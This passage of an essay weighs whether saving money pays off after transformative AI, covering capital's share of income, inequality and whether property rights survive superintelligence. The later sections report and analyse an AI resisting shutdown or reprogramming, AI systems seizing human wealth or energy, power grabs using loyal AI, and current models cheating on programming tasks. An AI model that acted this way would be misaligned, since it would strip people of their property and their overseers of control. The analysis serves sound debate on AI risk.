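People who want a particular bay, an original Vermeer or a higher rank than their neighbours could still use almost any amount of wealth. It would make sense for them to compare their investments with other people's, because even a fund that grows enormously can leave them less able to get these things if other people's investments grow faster. People who want ever larger minds could also spend vast sums, though each addition might benefit them less than the last.

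Wants that concern other people are harder to satisfy. Keynes expected that it would "remain reasonable to be economically purposive for others" after it had stopped being reasonable for oneself. A parent whose own needs are met may still want to help a poorer child. A philanthropist could find uses for a whole galaxy's resources, although money given before the transition might do more good. By contrast, someone who wants only a comfortable home, good food, entertainment and time with friends would gain very little from a second million once the first had paid for them.

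## Does capital matter more once human labour is worth little?

In the earlier table, the saver gained most from saving if she lost her wages but kept what she owned. The best argument that wealth will matter more after the transition than it does now is based on this possibility.

### Buying talent

Rudolf Laine, who expects money to survive, starts by observing that a rich person today can easily buy a factory or a data centre but has a much harder time hiring the best people. His main example is Blue Origin, the rocket company that Jeff Bezos founded in 2000, when he had $4.7 billion. SpaceX started two years later and still got far ahead of it. One reader objected that SpaceX never had less money than Blue Origin, once you count its investors and contracts. Laine's older example, the Wright brothers, is safer, because they had only the resources of a bicycle shop and still beat Samuel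 Langley's well-funded attempt to build an aeroplane.

Laine thinks talent is hard to buy because it is rare, because people without it struggle to recognise it, and because the most talented people often care about something other than pay. AI would remove most of these obstacles, so money would produce results much more reliably. Once an AI system had been shown to be a good researcher, anyone who could pay for the chips could run a thousand copies of it, and none of them would leave to start a rival company.

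Being able to hire AI helps a rich person who wants to cure a disease more than one who wants to beat a competitor, because the competitor can hire the same AI. The winner might be whoever could afford more copies, in which case wealth would decide many contests that talent decides now.

Laine then argues that people would lose bargaining power. Today, workers can strike, and citizens can tell their government that educating them will make the country stronger. Laine thinks states have treated people better since the industrial revolution partly because they needed skilled workers and prosperous customers. If AI ran the economy and the army, states would lose that reason, and a basic income would depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the AI. Democracies might keep paying it, but Laine notes that only about 13 per cent of people live in a liberal democracy.

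Finally, Laine expects people's starting positions to become permanent. People born without money can now get rich by founding a company, but instead of backing human founders, an investment fund could pay for hundreds of start-ups run entirely by AI. His best case is a society like Norway, but richer, more unequal and very static. Everyone lives well on the income from AI, but the few people who matter do so because of connections such as an uncle who once worked at OpenAI.

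Another reader pointed out that Google invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and had far more money than OpenAI and Anthropic, yet fell behind both. This is a reason to doubt that relative positions would become fixed as soon as AI became good at most jobs, though it doesn't refute Laine, because all three companies still depended on human judgement.

Laine opened his essay by disputing the claim that money won't matter after AGI. When Daniel Kokotajlo replied with a case against saving, Laine conceded that this opening was "probably a confusing and misleading move". He said he wasn't really interested in whether individuals should save and had been writing about humanity losing its influence. He said that if he had to tell a bystander to build up one thing, he would choose social connections over money, because they would also help in a world where politics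 counted for more than wealth.

### Hammers, hands and robots

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that, without strong redistribution, inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue that he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past because capital has needed workers. A third hammer is not much use to someone with two hands. As hammers pile up, each one earns less, while workers become relatively scarce and earn more. Trammell and Patel compare this to a desert where a few people own all the oases. If the owners keep digging until the desert is a swamp, they will have far more water to sell but will earn less in total. Robots that could work without people would not become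 less useful in this way as their numbers grew.

The elasticity of substitution, *s*, measures how easily production can replace labour with capital. If wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of equipment, and companies respond by using 20 per cent more equipment per worker, *s* is 2. If they use only 5 per cent more, *s* is 0.5. In a standard model of production, capital's share of income is

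*aKʳ* / (*aKʳ* + (1 − *a*)*Lʳ*), with *r* = (*s* − 1)/*s*

Here *K* and *L* are the amounts of capital and labour, and *a* is capital's share when both equal 1. Suppose *a* is one third and capital per worker grows a hundredfold. If *s* is 0.5, then *r* is −1 and *Kʳ* is 0.01, so capital's share falls from 33 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. If *s* is 2, then *r* is 0.5 and *Kʳ* is 10, so the share rises to about 83 per cent.

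The same model gives output, wages and the income from each unit of capital. The last three columns show multiples of the starting level.

| *s* | Capital's share | Output | Wages | Income per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 1.5 | 2.2 | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 33% | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 83% | 16 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Perfect substitutes | 98% | 34 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Each unit of capital can earn less even as capital's share of income rises. When *s* is 2, the owners' total income grows 40-fold, but they have a hundred times as much capital, so each unit earns 60 per cent less than before. Owners in this model therefore have to reinvest to get ahead. Someone who had lived on the income from one unit without adding to it would be poorer, even though workers' wages had quadrupled.

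Wages don't fall in any row of the table, because only the amount of capital changes. AI could still lower wages by letting machines do work that only people could do before, which would change the formula.

### Have machines been replacing workers?

Trammell and Patel give several reasons to think that *s* has been below 1. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong support for this in the United States. Capital's share of income in rich countries has historically stayed between 20 and 40 per cent, even though the amount of capital has grown enormously. Inventors have mostly tried to save labour rather than capital, which suggests that labour was scarcer. And if capital could have kept multiplying without more workers, better technology should have made growth accelerate, but the leading economies have grown fairly steadily for centuries.

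So far, AI may have worked more like the hammers than the robots. Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), in *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, estimate an elasticity of about 0.89 between AI and a combination of skilled workers and equipment, so more AI makes that combination more valuable. By their measure, the American stock of AI hardware, adjusted for quality, grew from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024, but AI still has a weight of only about 2.4 per cent in production. Estimates from an economy in which AI mostly helps people can't show what will happen when it can replace them. Trammell and Patel expect *s* to rise above 1, so low estimates from the past don't contradict them.

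Recent figures for workers' share of income look more like their forecast. Employees' pay and benefits fell to 49.6 per cent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* reports that another official measure fell from 63.9 per cent in early 2000 to 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, its lowest since 1947. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) series shows that labour's share was 1.6 per cent lower in the third quarter than a year earlier.

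These figures don't determine *s*. If *s* were 2, a 2.5-fold rise in capital per worker would explain the whole fall from 63.9 to 52.8 per cent. But labour's share could fall just as much with *s* at 0.5 if workers lost bargaining power or companies faced less competition. GDN Online attributes the long decline partly to weaker unions and globalisation. S&P Global (2026) calls AI a leading contributor to the decline since the pandemic. However, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports the economist Gregory Daco's view that the recent productivity gains predate AI. Whatever the cause, workers still receive about half of all income, and a decline of this size is poor evidence that their share will approach zero.

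### Who would own the robots?

If nearly all income came from capital, income would be distributed about as unequally as capital. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the American Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own.

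If everyone held their wealth in the same fund, the Gini coefficient for income would therefore rise to about 0.75. But poorer households have much of their wealth in houses, which Trammell and Patel expect to benefit less from automation than companies do. The richest 1 per cent of American households own 54 per cent of the public shares held by households, the next 9 per cent own 39 per cent, and everyone else owns 7 per cent. Those figures imply a Gini coefficient of about 0.9 for shares. Trammell and Patel suggest that the coefficient for income might reach about 0.95. The highest recorded national figure is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

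Inequality could rise further if some people saved more than others. Suppose two people start with equal wealth, and one reinvests 90 per cent of the return while the other reinvests half. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, the first will be about one and a half times as rich as the second after 20 years. If it earns 20 per cent, the first will be about four times as rich. A family that spends its fortune today can rebuild it by working, but after full automation it would have almost no way to do so.

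Poor countries would face the same difficulty. Many have caught up with richer ones by combining cheap labour with imported machines. If nobody needed the labour, each country's income per person would stay roughly proportional to the capital it started with. Oil and minerals would help only a little at first, because natural resources account for about 5 per cent of the world's income.

These forecasts assume that governments don't redistribute much, and Trammell and Patel favour a global tax on capital. The forecasts also concern relative positions. Trammell and Patel acknowledge in a later note that wages might be very high in absolute terms even when production no longer needs workers.

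### A tiny share of a vast economy

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo shows how labour's share could vanish without workers as a group becoming poorer. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can do every kind of valuable work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. He separates "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy, from "supplementary" work, such as hospitality, which could stay the same size without holding back growth. The economy eventually automates all the bottlenecks. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

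*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*)

where *Q* is the total computing power, *H* is the computing power it would take to do what human workers do, and *A* is the output from each unit. Workers earn the value of the computing power they save, or *AH* in total. Their share of income is *H*/(*Q* + *H*), which approaches zero as *Q* grows, but the wages themselves don't. People in supplementary jobs earn less than it would cost to replace them, since otherwise somebody would automate their work.

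Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that all the world's computers together perform about 10²¹. For 8 billion people, *H* would be between 8 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁷. Computing power would have to grow between 80,000-fold and 8-million-fold, or 16 to 23 doublings, before labour's share fell to half. The comparison is crude because an AI may need far less computing power than a brain to do a particular job. But Restrepo also cites an eventual limit of 10⁵⁴ operations a second, at which labour's share would be negligible on any of these estimates.

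He also argues that total wages can't fall below their level before AGI. If some workers moved to a zone without AGI and worked exactly as they do now, they would produce output worth at least their old wages. If that were more than they earned outside the zone, moving them there would raise the economy's total output, which is impossible if competitive markets already put everyone to their best use.

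This result is less reassuring for individual workers. Total wages can rise while a particular profession is ruined. If the computing power is already available, a profession's pay could drop suddenly when AI learns the last task that only its members could do. The argument also assumes that only skills and computing power are scarce. If data centres outbid the zone for land and energy, wages could fall. Restrepo replies that the combined income from work, land and other scarce resources would still rise, but that doesn't help a worker who owns no land.

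How much their wages will buy matters more to savers than labour's share of the economy. In Restrepo's model, that share could fall to a thousandth of a per cent while workers on average earned more than they do now. They would then need savings to keep up with people who own capital, but not to survive.

### How far can capital's share rise?

The economist Brian Albrecht doubts that labour's share of income will get anywhere near zero. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he finds it plausible that AI will make it easier to replace workers with machines and raise capital's share, perhaps to 70 or 80 per cent. But he argues that capital's share can reach 100 per cent only if machines are perfect substitutes for people or if capital grows forever. Investors will keep adding capital only while the return covers depreciation and compensates them for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30 per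 cent of its value each year and savers want another 3 per cent, new capital must earn 33 per cent a year, however much already exists.

The example with *s* = 2 supports him. As capital grows without limit in that model, the income from each unit falls towards a third of its starting level. If capital earned 12 per cent a year at first, its return would fall towards 4 per cent, which might not cover ordinary wear. Investors would then stop adding capital while workers still received part of the income. For capital to grow forever, AI would have to make capital more productive as well as make workers easier to replace.

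Two parts of Albrecht's argument are weaker. AI chips lose value largely because newer ones provide the same computing power for less money. Luduvice and Pinheiro find that quality-adjusted prices fell by about 27 per cent a year between 2013 and 2024. This hurts owners of old chips, but it also lets new investors build more capacity with the same money. Albrecht also says that perfect substitution would make labour worthless however much capital existed. But in the last row of the table, wages don't change, because the robots' output is added to the workers' output without affecting it. A worker's wage approaches zero only if the machine that could replace her becomes almost free to run.

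Albrecht also objects to the tax on capital. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, they will invest less until returns rise again. Workers will then have less equipment, so their wages will fall. This is a serious objection during the transition, when many people will still depend on wages. It matters much less once wages are a small part of income, because the tax can then reduce little wage income, and the government can pay people directly from the proceeds.

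### Will people still want people?

In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson argues that some work will keep its value because a human does it. He expects people to prefer human partners, human art and human podcasters, flaws included. He also thinks Trammell and Patel are inconsistent about human nature, because they expect people with every comfort to keep envying those who have more, but don't expect people to keep wanting things from other people.

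This disagreement is also about substitution, but between human and machine products. If people always spent 30 per cent of their income on human work, however cheap robots' products became, workers would always receive about 30 per cent of all income. If people switched to cheap machine-made alternatives, that share would shrink. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that some customers may insist on a human athlete or artist. Their conclusion requires only that most people find the machine's version close enough that they don't shift their spending towards human work as they get richer.

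Thompson also points to farming, which employed 81 per cent of Americans in 1810 and about 1 per cent two centuries later. People found new and better-paid jobs that nobody in 1810 could have imagined, but these were jobs that machines couldn't do. AGI could do most new jobs too, which would leave people with those where customers care who does the work.

It is hard to say how many people such jobs could support. One podcaster can entertain millions of listeners, so even a strong preference for human podcasters might provide a living for only a few. Personal care could employ more people, because a carer can look after only a few people at a time. Thompson is encouraging his daughter to pursue art, but says he is also "working quite hard" to build up capital for her.

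### What the forecast takes for granted

Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that inequality would grow without limit if all of Trammell and Patel's premises held. He counts four that they state:

- AI makes the world stable enough for families to pass on their wealth indefinitely.
- Capital earns high returns, and the largest investors have access to the best opportunities.
- AI and robots can replace all human labour.
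- Governments don't redistribute much.

He then adds four that they leave unstated:

- Humanity survives and thrives.
- Humans remain the main owners of capital.
- They stay in control of their decisions and invest sensibly, although machines can outthink them.
- Everyone respects private property, however large the holdings become.

Even if courts protected all human property, AI systems that could own assets might build wealth faster than humans. Suppose AI systems start with 1 per cent of all capital and increase their holdings by 30 per cent a year, while humans increase theirs by 20 per cent. The AI systems would own half of all capital after about 57 years and 97 per cent after a century. Human wealth would have grown more than 30,000-fold by the halfway point, so people could still be extremely comfortable. But they would eventually lose most of the influence that comes with owning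 capital, which is what Laine was worried about.

Scott Alexander doubts that people's positions relative to one another would become fixed. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, his Astral Codex Ten reply to Laine, he says voters would quite likely tax the rich more heavily once the economy no longer needed human entrepreneurs. Large families might also divide some fortunes, but he expects this to make little difference because other rich people would keep theirs intact.

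He also imagines that everyone receives a basic income of $50,000 and that investments grow 1,000-fold in the first year after the singularity. Someone who invested half of that income would have $25 million a year later, while a neighbour who spent it all would have only the next $50,000. This return is an extreme guess, but the example shows that people could start with nothing and still become rich if they had some income to invest early. They wouldn't catch up with a billionaire whose fortune had also grown 1,000-fold. People born centuries later, after returns had fallen, would find it hard to catch up with either the early investors or the billionaire.

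Alexander has since suggested, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*, that well-off people need only a little capital to stay well off. If the economy grows 100-fold, he points out, someone with $25,000 in shares today would have $2.5 million. This assumes the shares keep pace with the economy, which is uncertain. The owner would probably have to reinvest the dividends, and new private companies might take much of the growth. Private companies already hold 19 per cent of American corporate capital, up from 8 per cent in 2000, according to Trammell and Patel. But even if the shares grew only a tenth as much as the economy, they would be worth $250,000.

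## Would today's property rights still be honoured?

A share that rises 100-fold in value benefits its owner only if others still recognise her ownership. Even if machines come to generate nearly all of the world's income, today's savers will receive it only if courts, companies and governments, or whatever replaces them, keep honouring their claims. In the formula for the worth of saving, *h* is the chance that they do.

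### A record and someone to enforce it

In practice, a property right is a record plus somebody able and willing to enforce it. An investor in a stock fund appears in her broker's database. The fund appears in the records of the companies it owns, and those companies appear in land registers as the owners of warehouses and offices. If a stranger moves into one of the warehouses, the company takes its deed to court and the police remove him.

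Backup copies of ownership registers would help if a war destroyed the originals, but not if the police could no longer overpower a thief or the government had stopped caring about the owner. Jan Kulveit adds that a state also has to notice when somebody breaks the rules. Officials who can't follow what AI-run companies are doing may not know that anything has been taken.

### The argument that power decides

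In January 2026, the AI safety researcher Simon Lermen criticised people who expect to exchange their OpenAI shares for moons and galaxies. He argued that property always depends on somebody's power, and that a superintelligence would have more power than any owner, court or army. He compared human owners to the Aztecs, whose gold the Spanish took. Lermen thought a superintelligence would obviously keep the universe for its own purposes rather than hand it to humans, do what they asked and perhaps let a later model replace it.

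He didn't think formal respect for the law would save human owners either. A much more intelligent trading partner could persuade them to sign away everything they had, and the contracts would be valid. Another critic points out that people already accept manipulative advertising, small print and lobbying. One remedy would be to protect adults from AI systems roughly as the law protects children from adults. An owner who needed a trustworthy adviser's approval before selling anything would be harder to cheat, but she would have less control over her property.

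If there were many AI systems, they might respect each other's property because fighting would waste resources. Lermen saw no reason for them to respect human property too. Similarly, people ignore the territory dogs mark by urinating on trees when deciding who owns a park.

Lermen argued that even a benevolent AI would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed at the singularity. It might want everyone to live well without wanting people who bought the right shares in 2023 to live better than people who didn't. This is a problem for savers even if the transition goes well. But a benevolent AI might also care about keeping promises. Some people have gone without things for decades because they trusted that the law would protect their savings. Taking those savings would harm them, though a generous basic income might make up for it.

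Eliezer Yudkowsky is equally dismissive of human property rights. In remarks quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, he compares relying on them to scrawling "I OWN YOU" on a card in crayon and showing it to the sea. Kulveit, also quoted there, describes two levels of "cope", in which people first tell themselves that their labour will always be valuable and then, once they stop believing that, tell themselves the same about their shares in AI companies.

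A superintelligence that is indifferent to people might not honour their property rights. However, AI companies train their systems to follow instructions, including instructions to obey the law. How much this protects savers depends on how well the training works and who writes the instructions.

### An AI that follows its instructions

Scott Alexander, replying to Lermen, agreed that nobody will get anything if AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers didn't intend. If it is aligned, he thinks it will probably be aligned in the way companies are attempting now. OpenAI, for example, publishes the Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. Alexander expects companies to keep using such documents to instruct AI systems to serve their users, obey national law and defer to some sort of corporate board, which would include the government once officials realised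 what was at stake.

These are the instructions you would give a good remote worker, and Alexander doubts that companies will have time to replace them before superintelligence arrives. Policymakers would then ask their law-abiding superintelligences how to avoid a catastrophe and get excellent advice. Government and business after the singularity would grow out of what existed before it, and money could remain valuable. The people in charge would be rich and want to keep the existing order, and a communist revolution would be as hard to organise as ever. Alexander presented this scenario as one of many possibilities.

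One critic answered that the Model Spec is meant for chatbots and tells models not to act as law enforcers. An AI that obeys the law will not steal a saver's shares, but it may not stop anyone else from stealing them. The AI systems that police the economy would need different instructions. Another reader pointed out that current models sometimes cheat on programming tasks, which suggests that they haven't fully absorbed their existing instructions. A third replied that training had rewarded this cheating, and that models otherwise generally follow the Model Spec.

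The instructions also have to stay in place. Lermen doubts that a chief executive with a personally loyal superintelligence would step down because the board had a legal right to dismiss him. Alexander thinks such an AI would be hard to get, because the executive would have to replace the company's alignment researchers with people who were both loyal and extremely competent, then retrain every important model, probably over several months, without anyone telling the government. The company would also need a big enough lead that no rival could intervene.

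These obstacles make a one-man coup unlikely, but they would do less to stop a larger group. One reader asked whether a whole company might use its AI against everyone else. Another critic noted that directors and engineers decide what an AI should value, while ordinary shareholders have no direct say. A committee of executives and officials could therefore prevent a coup and still decide that outside shareholders were owed nothing. Alexander replied that if enough of the existing system is involved, its members may keep money for the same reasons that the system keeps it now. They would want to protect their own fortunes, and the easiest way might be to protect everyone's.

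### Retiring among robots

Robin Hanson's answer, in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), relies on law rather than on AI systems having good values. He thinks people should choose their future robots as they would choose a foreign country to retire in. They would look for low prices, people they liked and little risk of robbery, and would hardly care how the locals answered surveys about their values. If the robots use the same law to keep the peace among themselves and with humans, he argues, people's "retirement income" should buy them a comfortable life in a very strange world.

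In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson considers the philosopher David Chalmers's ideal of AI systems that provably have benign values and build only successors that share them. He thinks it would be easier and safer to enforce contracts in which older generations pay younger ones to preserve specific loyalties.

Hanson's comparison assumes that the locals obey their own law. In *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, Katja Grace, who was initially sceptical, tries to explain why they would. Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants. Law prevents this if a large majority commits in advance to defending whoever is under attack. Anyone who wants to rob a minority must then win over most of that majority at the same time, and each person they approach might report them. A successful robbery also makes another easier to organise, so the robbers have to worry that they will be the next victims.

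Neither reason depends on people being kind. Grace accepts that compassion may partly explain why people honour property rights today, and we have no society without compassion to compare. The nearest evidence she can think of is how criminals and hated minorities are treated. She believes they usually fare much better than they would without law, though she says she hasn't looked into it extensively.

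A simple model can show how much the fear of being next would have to weigh. Suppose humans own a share *s* of all wealth and AI systems own the rest. If the AI systems take everything and divide it in proportion to what each already has, each one's wealth is multiplied by 1/(1 − *s*). But the precedent also gives each of them an extra chance *p* of losing everything later. An AI that cares only about its average wealth will favour the robbery if

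(1 − *p*) / (1 − *s*) > 1

which simplifies to *p* < *s*. If humans own 1 per cent of all wealth, robbing them pays only if the extra risk is below 1 per cent. If humans own 90 per cent, it pays at any risk below 90 per cent. The model leaves out the cost of the fight and the work that nobody would do afterward, both of which would protect humans.

On this reasoning, human property is most at risk when people own nearly everything and AI systems do nearly all the work, which is roughly how the transition might begin. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly expects AI systems to seize people's wealth at some point if people aren't losing it fast enough, and says this has often happened to groups that were rich but otherwise powerless.

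Grace describes two situations in which the protection fails. In the first, one agent is more powerful than all the others combined, so it needs no coalition and has nobody to fear. In the second, there is an obvious dividing line between humans and AIs. If everyone can see that only humans will be robbed, no AI needs to worry about being next, and *p* is close to zero. Grace therefore thinks it would be terrible to put humans and AI systems under separate laws. She would prefer a great variety of robots and human–robot mixtures, so that nobody could say exactly where "us" ended.

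### Should AI systems own property?

Some people would go further and give AI systems property of their own, so that they have something to lose. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start from the position of an AI whose goals differ from its owner's. Under present law, a company can switch such an AI off or reprogram it, and will usually want to. The AI then has a reason to resist, which gives people a stronger reason to strike first. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other side does. These payoffs, with the humans' listed first, are made up to illustrate it:

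| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Humans attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Humans and AIs would both rather have peace than war, but neither can trust the other. A treaty wouldn't help, because a side that had been destroyed couldn't sue over the breach. Courts can enforce smaller bargains, though. An AI might provide a cure for a cancer in exchange for computing power to use as it liked. Suppose many such trades are worth another 10 to each side, as long as both survive. Mutual peace is now worth 13 to each, while attacking a peaceful partner still brings only 4, so a side that expects peace does better to keep it. War remains possible, because a side that expects an attack would still do better to fight. Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already can.

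Salib and Goldstein concede that the scheme fails once humans have nothing to offer. AI systems might trade with people for their land or minerals, but only until they had bought them all. After that, trade would depend on whether human work was worth anything to the AI systems, which depends on what they are short of. If they are short of chips, they might pay people to maintain the data centres and keep the chips for better uses, since people don't need AI chips to live. If they are short of energy, humans compete with them for it, and Salib and Goldstein say that an AI would have a strong incentive to take over power production and "let humans starve in the dark." Someone who has retired on her dividends would be in this position, because she uses energy and does no work.

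Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AI systems that owned property would leave people's holdings alone, even if all human labour were obsolete, because each would fear losing its own property next. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. He gives the example of Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution and take it, and Alaska couldn't stop them. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that nobody's property would be safe afterward. He adds that even an AI that wanted only paperclips could work, invest and buy them instead of risking a revolution.

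Alaska is an easy case, however. Its $1 trillion is less than 1 per cent of American wealth, so by the rule above, robbing it would be a mistake if that gave the other states even a 1 per cent chance of being robbed too. Human wealth would be a much bigger temptation at the start of the transition.

In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan raised the separate objection that AI systems could agree to take property only from owners who produce nothing, which would leave every useful AI safe. Assadi replied that AI progress will make each generation of AI obsolete, so a system that expects to become useless has a reason to insist that useless owners keep their property. Filan thought that AI systems might be upgraded indefinitely, and Assadi asked why humans couldn't be upgraded too, perhaps as digital copies of their brains.

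Assadi's reply works best for AI systems that want to enjoy their wealth after they stop working. An AI that cared only about proving theorems could leave everything to a better theorem-prover and lose nothing. It would want its heir's property to be safe, but a rule that protected only useful owners would be enough, because the heir would be useful.

Assadi accepts that his argument fails if one AI quickly surpasses everyone else, since that AI would have nobody to fear. He puts the chance of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves its own software, at 5 to 10 per cent. He also assumes that AI systems will struggle to coordinate perfectly, because they will still have secrets from each other and trouble keeping promises.

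Mowshowitz thinks that even if the scheme works, AI systems will find it hard to do business unless they can own things. If they can, they will be the best investors, and he expects them to end up with all the capital even if everyone respects every human property claim.

### Losing ground without losing anything

AI researcher Beren Millidge explains in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) how humans could lose power even if the transition is peaceful and they own all the capital at the start. He compares them to the landowning aristocrats who owned most of the capital before the industrial revolution and later lost their dominance to industrialists.

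Rudolf Laine's forecast that people's relative wealth will become fixed depends on everyone earning the same return. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, everyone will have about equally good AI investment advisers, so all existing fortunes will grow at the same rate. Millidge doubts that owners can buy a share of the whole economy. Most growth in an economic revolution comes from new companies in new industries, while a typical index fund holds established ones. The fastest-growing companies may also need little outside money, so their founders can keep most of the shares.

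Human investors would struggle to collect all the gains even if AI companies had to borrow from them. Suppose three AI companies each want to borrow $100 for a year. The first could earn $40 with it, the second $20 and the third $10. If the investors charge everyone 20 per cent, the third company doesn't borrow and the first keeps $20. To collect the whole $70, the investors would have to know what each company could earn and charge it that amount. AI companies in new industries would know far more about their prospects than the investors did, so some would have money left over to invest for themselves.

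Even small losses to newcomers add up over repeated rounds of growth. If existing owners lose 1 per cent of the total in each round, and those newcomers count as existing owners in the next, the original owners' share after *n* rounds is 0.99ⁿ. It falls to half after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks that existing owners in today's economy probably get less than half of the new value. If the original owners kept only half of their share in each round, they would hold less than 1 per cent after seven rounds. Faster growth makes the rounds shorter, so their share would shrink sooner.

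The same thing happens if human wealth simply grows more slowly than the total. Suppose humans own everything at first, their wealth grows by 5 per cent a year, and total wealth grows by 30 per cent. After *t* years, their share is

(1.05 / 1.30)*ᵗ*

| Years | Human wealth | Total wealth | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 5 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 34% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 13.8 | 12% |
| 20 | 2.7 | 190 | 1.4% |

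After ten years, people are 63 per cent richer than when they started but own only about 12 per cent of everything, even though nobody has stolen from them. Savers who want what robots produce are better off. But if land prices have risen in line with total wealth, savers bidding against AI systems for land can afford only about an eighth as much of it as before.

The gap between 5 and 30 per cent needs an explanation, because people who owned a slice of every company and reinvested all their returns would keep up. Part of the gap could come from missing out on new companies, and part from spending. Someone who earned 30 per cent and spent five sixths of it would also see her wealth grow by 5 per cent a year.

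Millidge's calculation also assumes that wealth leaks only one way. Suppose people lose 1 per cent of their share to AI systems in each round, but AI systems pay 0.1 per cent of theirs to people, perhaps as a tax. The human share *x* then stops falling when

0.01*x* = 0.001(1 − *x*)

which gives *x* = 1/11, or about 9 per cent. A very small tax would therefore be enough to keep people from losing everything, as long as they could still collect it.

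Shareholders may find it harder to collect their returns than to keep their legal title. Millidge points out that managers usually know much more about a company than its shareholders do, and that shareholders with small stakes in many companies have little reason to supervise any of them. Both problems would get worse if AI systems ran the companies. People might remain the legal owners long after they had lost control, and their dividends would then depend on managers they couldn't understand or dismiss.

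Readers criticised *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, the LessWrong version of the essay, from opposite directions. One thought people would keep most of the capital if they had loyal AI systems as capable as any independent ones, like aristocrats with their own devoted industrialists and workers. Another asked why a very powerful AI that disliked the results of capitalism would keep following its rules. A third noted that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, although others replied that few of them can live on rents from land.

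Millidge and Assadi recommend opposite policies. Millidge would ban AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves financially, because they would gradually take over the economy. Assadi would let them own property, because he thinks AI systems with nothing to lose are more dangerous. If Assadi is right, his plan could make savers very rich while their share of the world's wealth shrinks. Millidge's plan would preserve that share, but only if every major country enforced the ban.

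### What is left for the saver

If savers do not keep everything they own, the case for saving depends heavily on what happens instead. Suppose one person has $100,000 in a fund and her neighbour has nothing. The figures below are in today's purchasing power, and only the last row includes growth.

| Outcome | Saver | Neighbour | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI takes over and keeps everything | $0 | $0 | $0 |
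| A small group seizes power, cancels old claims and pays everyone $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
| A government takes half of all wealth and shares it equally | $81,250 | $31,250 | $50,000 |
| Human wealth grows 5 per cent a year for ten years while total wealth grows 30 per cent | $163,000 | $0 | $163,000 |

Saving makes the biggest difference in the last row, where humanity loses most of its share of the world's wealth. Saving can still be worthwhile if people own only a tiny fraction of the future economy, because humanity's share of wealth doesn't determine an individual's standard of living.

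The second row could turn out differently, because a small group can choose whom to reward. It might honour ordinary people's savings to keep them quiet, which would cost it little, and confiscate only its rivals' fortunes. Or it might give everything to its friends. Mowshowitz expects most such groups to redistribute something but make sure they stay in control. Laine's preference for social connections over money would make sense in this case, though connections would be useless against an AI that wanted nothing from anyone.

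The third row uses the world's present wealth of about $500 trillion, or $62,500 for each of 8 billion people. Sharing half of it equally gives each person $31,250, so everyone with less than the average gains. A saver with $10,000 would end up with $36,250. But her savings would matter less, and she would have less reason to add to them, because she keeps only half of each extra dollar and already has the payment.

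Mowshowitz expects voters to tax extreme fortunes heavily if they still control the government. He thinks a very small tax could support everyone in a rich enough economy. He is less confident that voters would keep control once their work and military service were no longer needed, and he describes payments to people without leverage as charity. One critic of such pessimism replies that states collect taxes by threatening force, whether or not taxpayers are willing, and that citizens of a democracy would still have their votes. Those votes would protect them as long as the people or machines that carry out the threats take orders from the elected government.

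## What happened to wealth when earlier social orders ended?

People have held shares, bonds and land through revolutions, conquests and hyperinflations that few of them saw coming. There is no legal precedent on whether a superintelligence must honour such claims, so what happened to these earlier owners' claims is the best evidence we have about *h*, the chance that others will honour a claim after such a break.

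### Markets that closed

Investors base much of what they expect on American shares, which have done unusually well. *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century* (Jorion and Goetzmann, 1999) collected share-price indexes for 39 markets going back to the 1920s. American prices rose by 4.3 per cent a year after inflation from 1921 to 1996, faster than in any other country. The median for the other countries was 0.8 per cent. Leaving out dividends, $1 would have grown to about $23 at the American rate and to $1.80 at the median rate.

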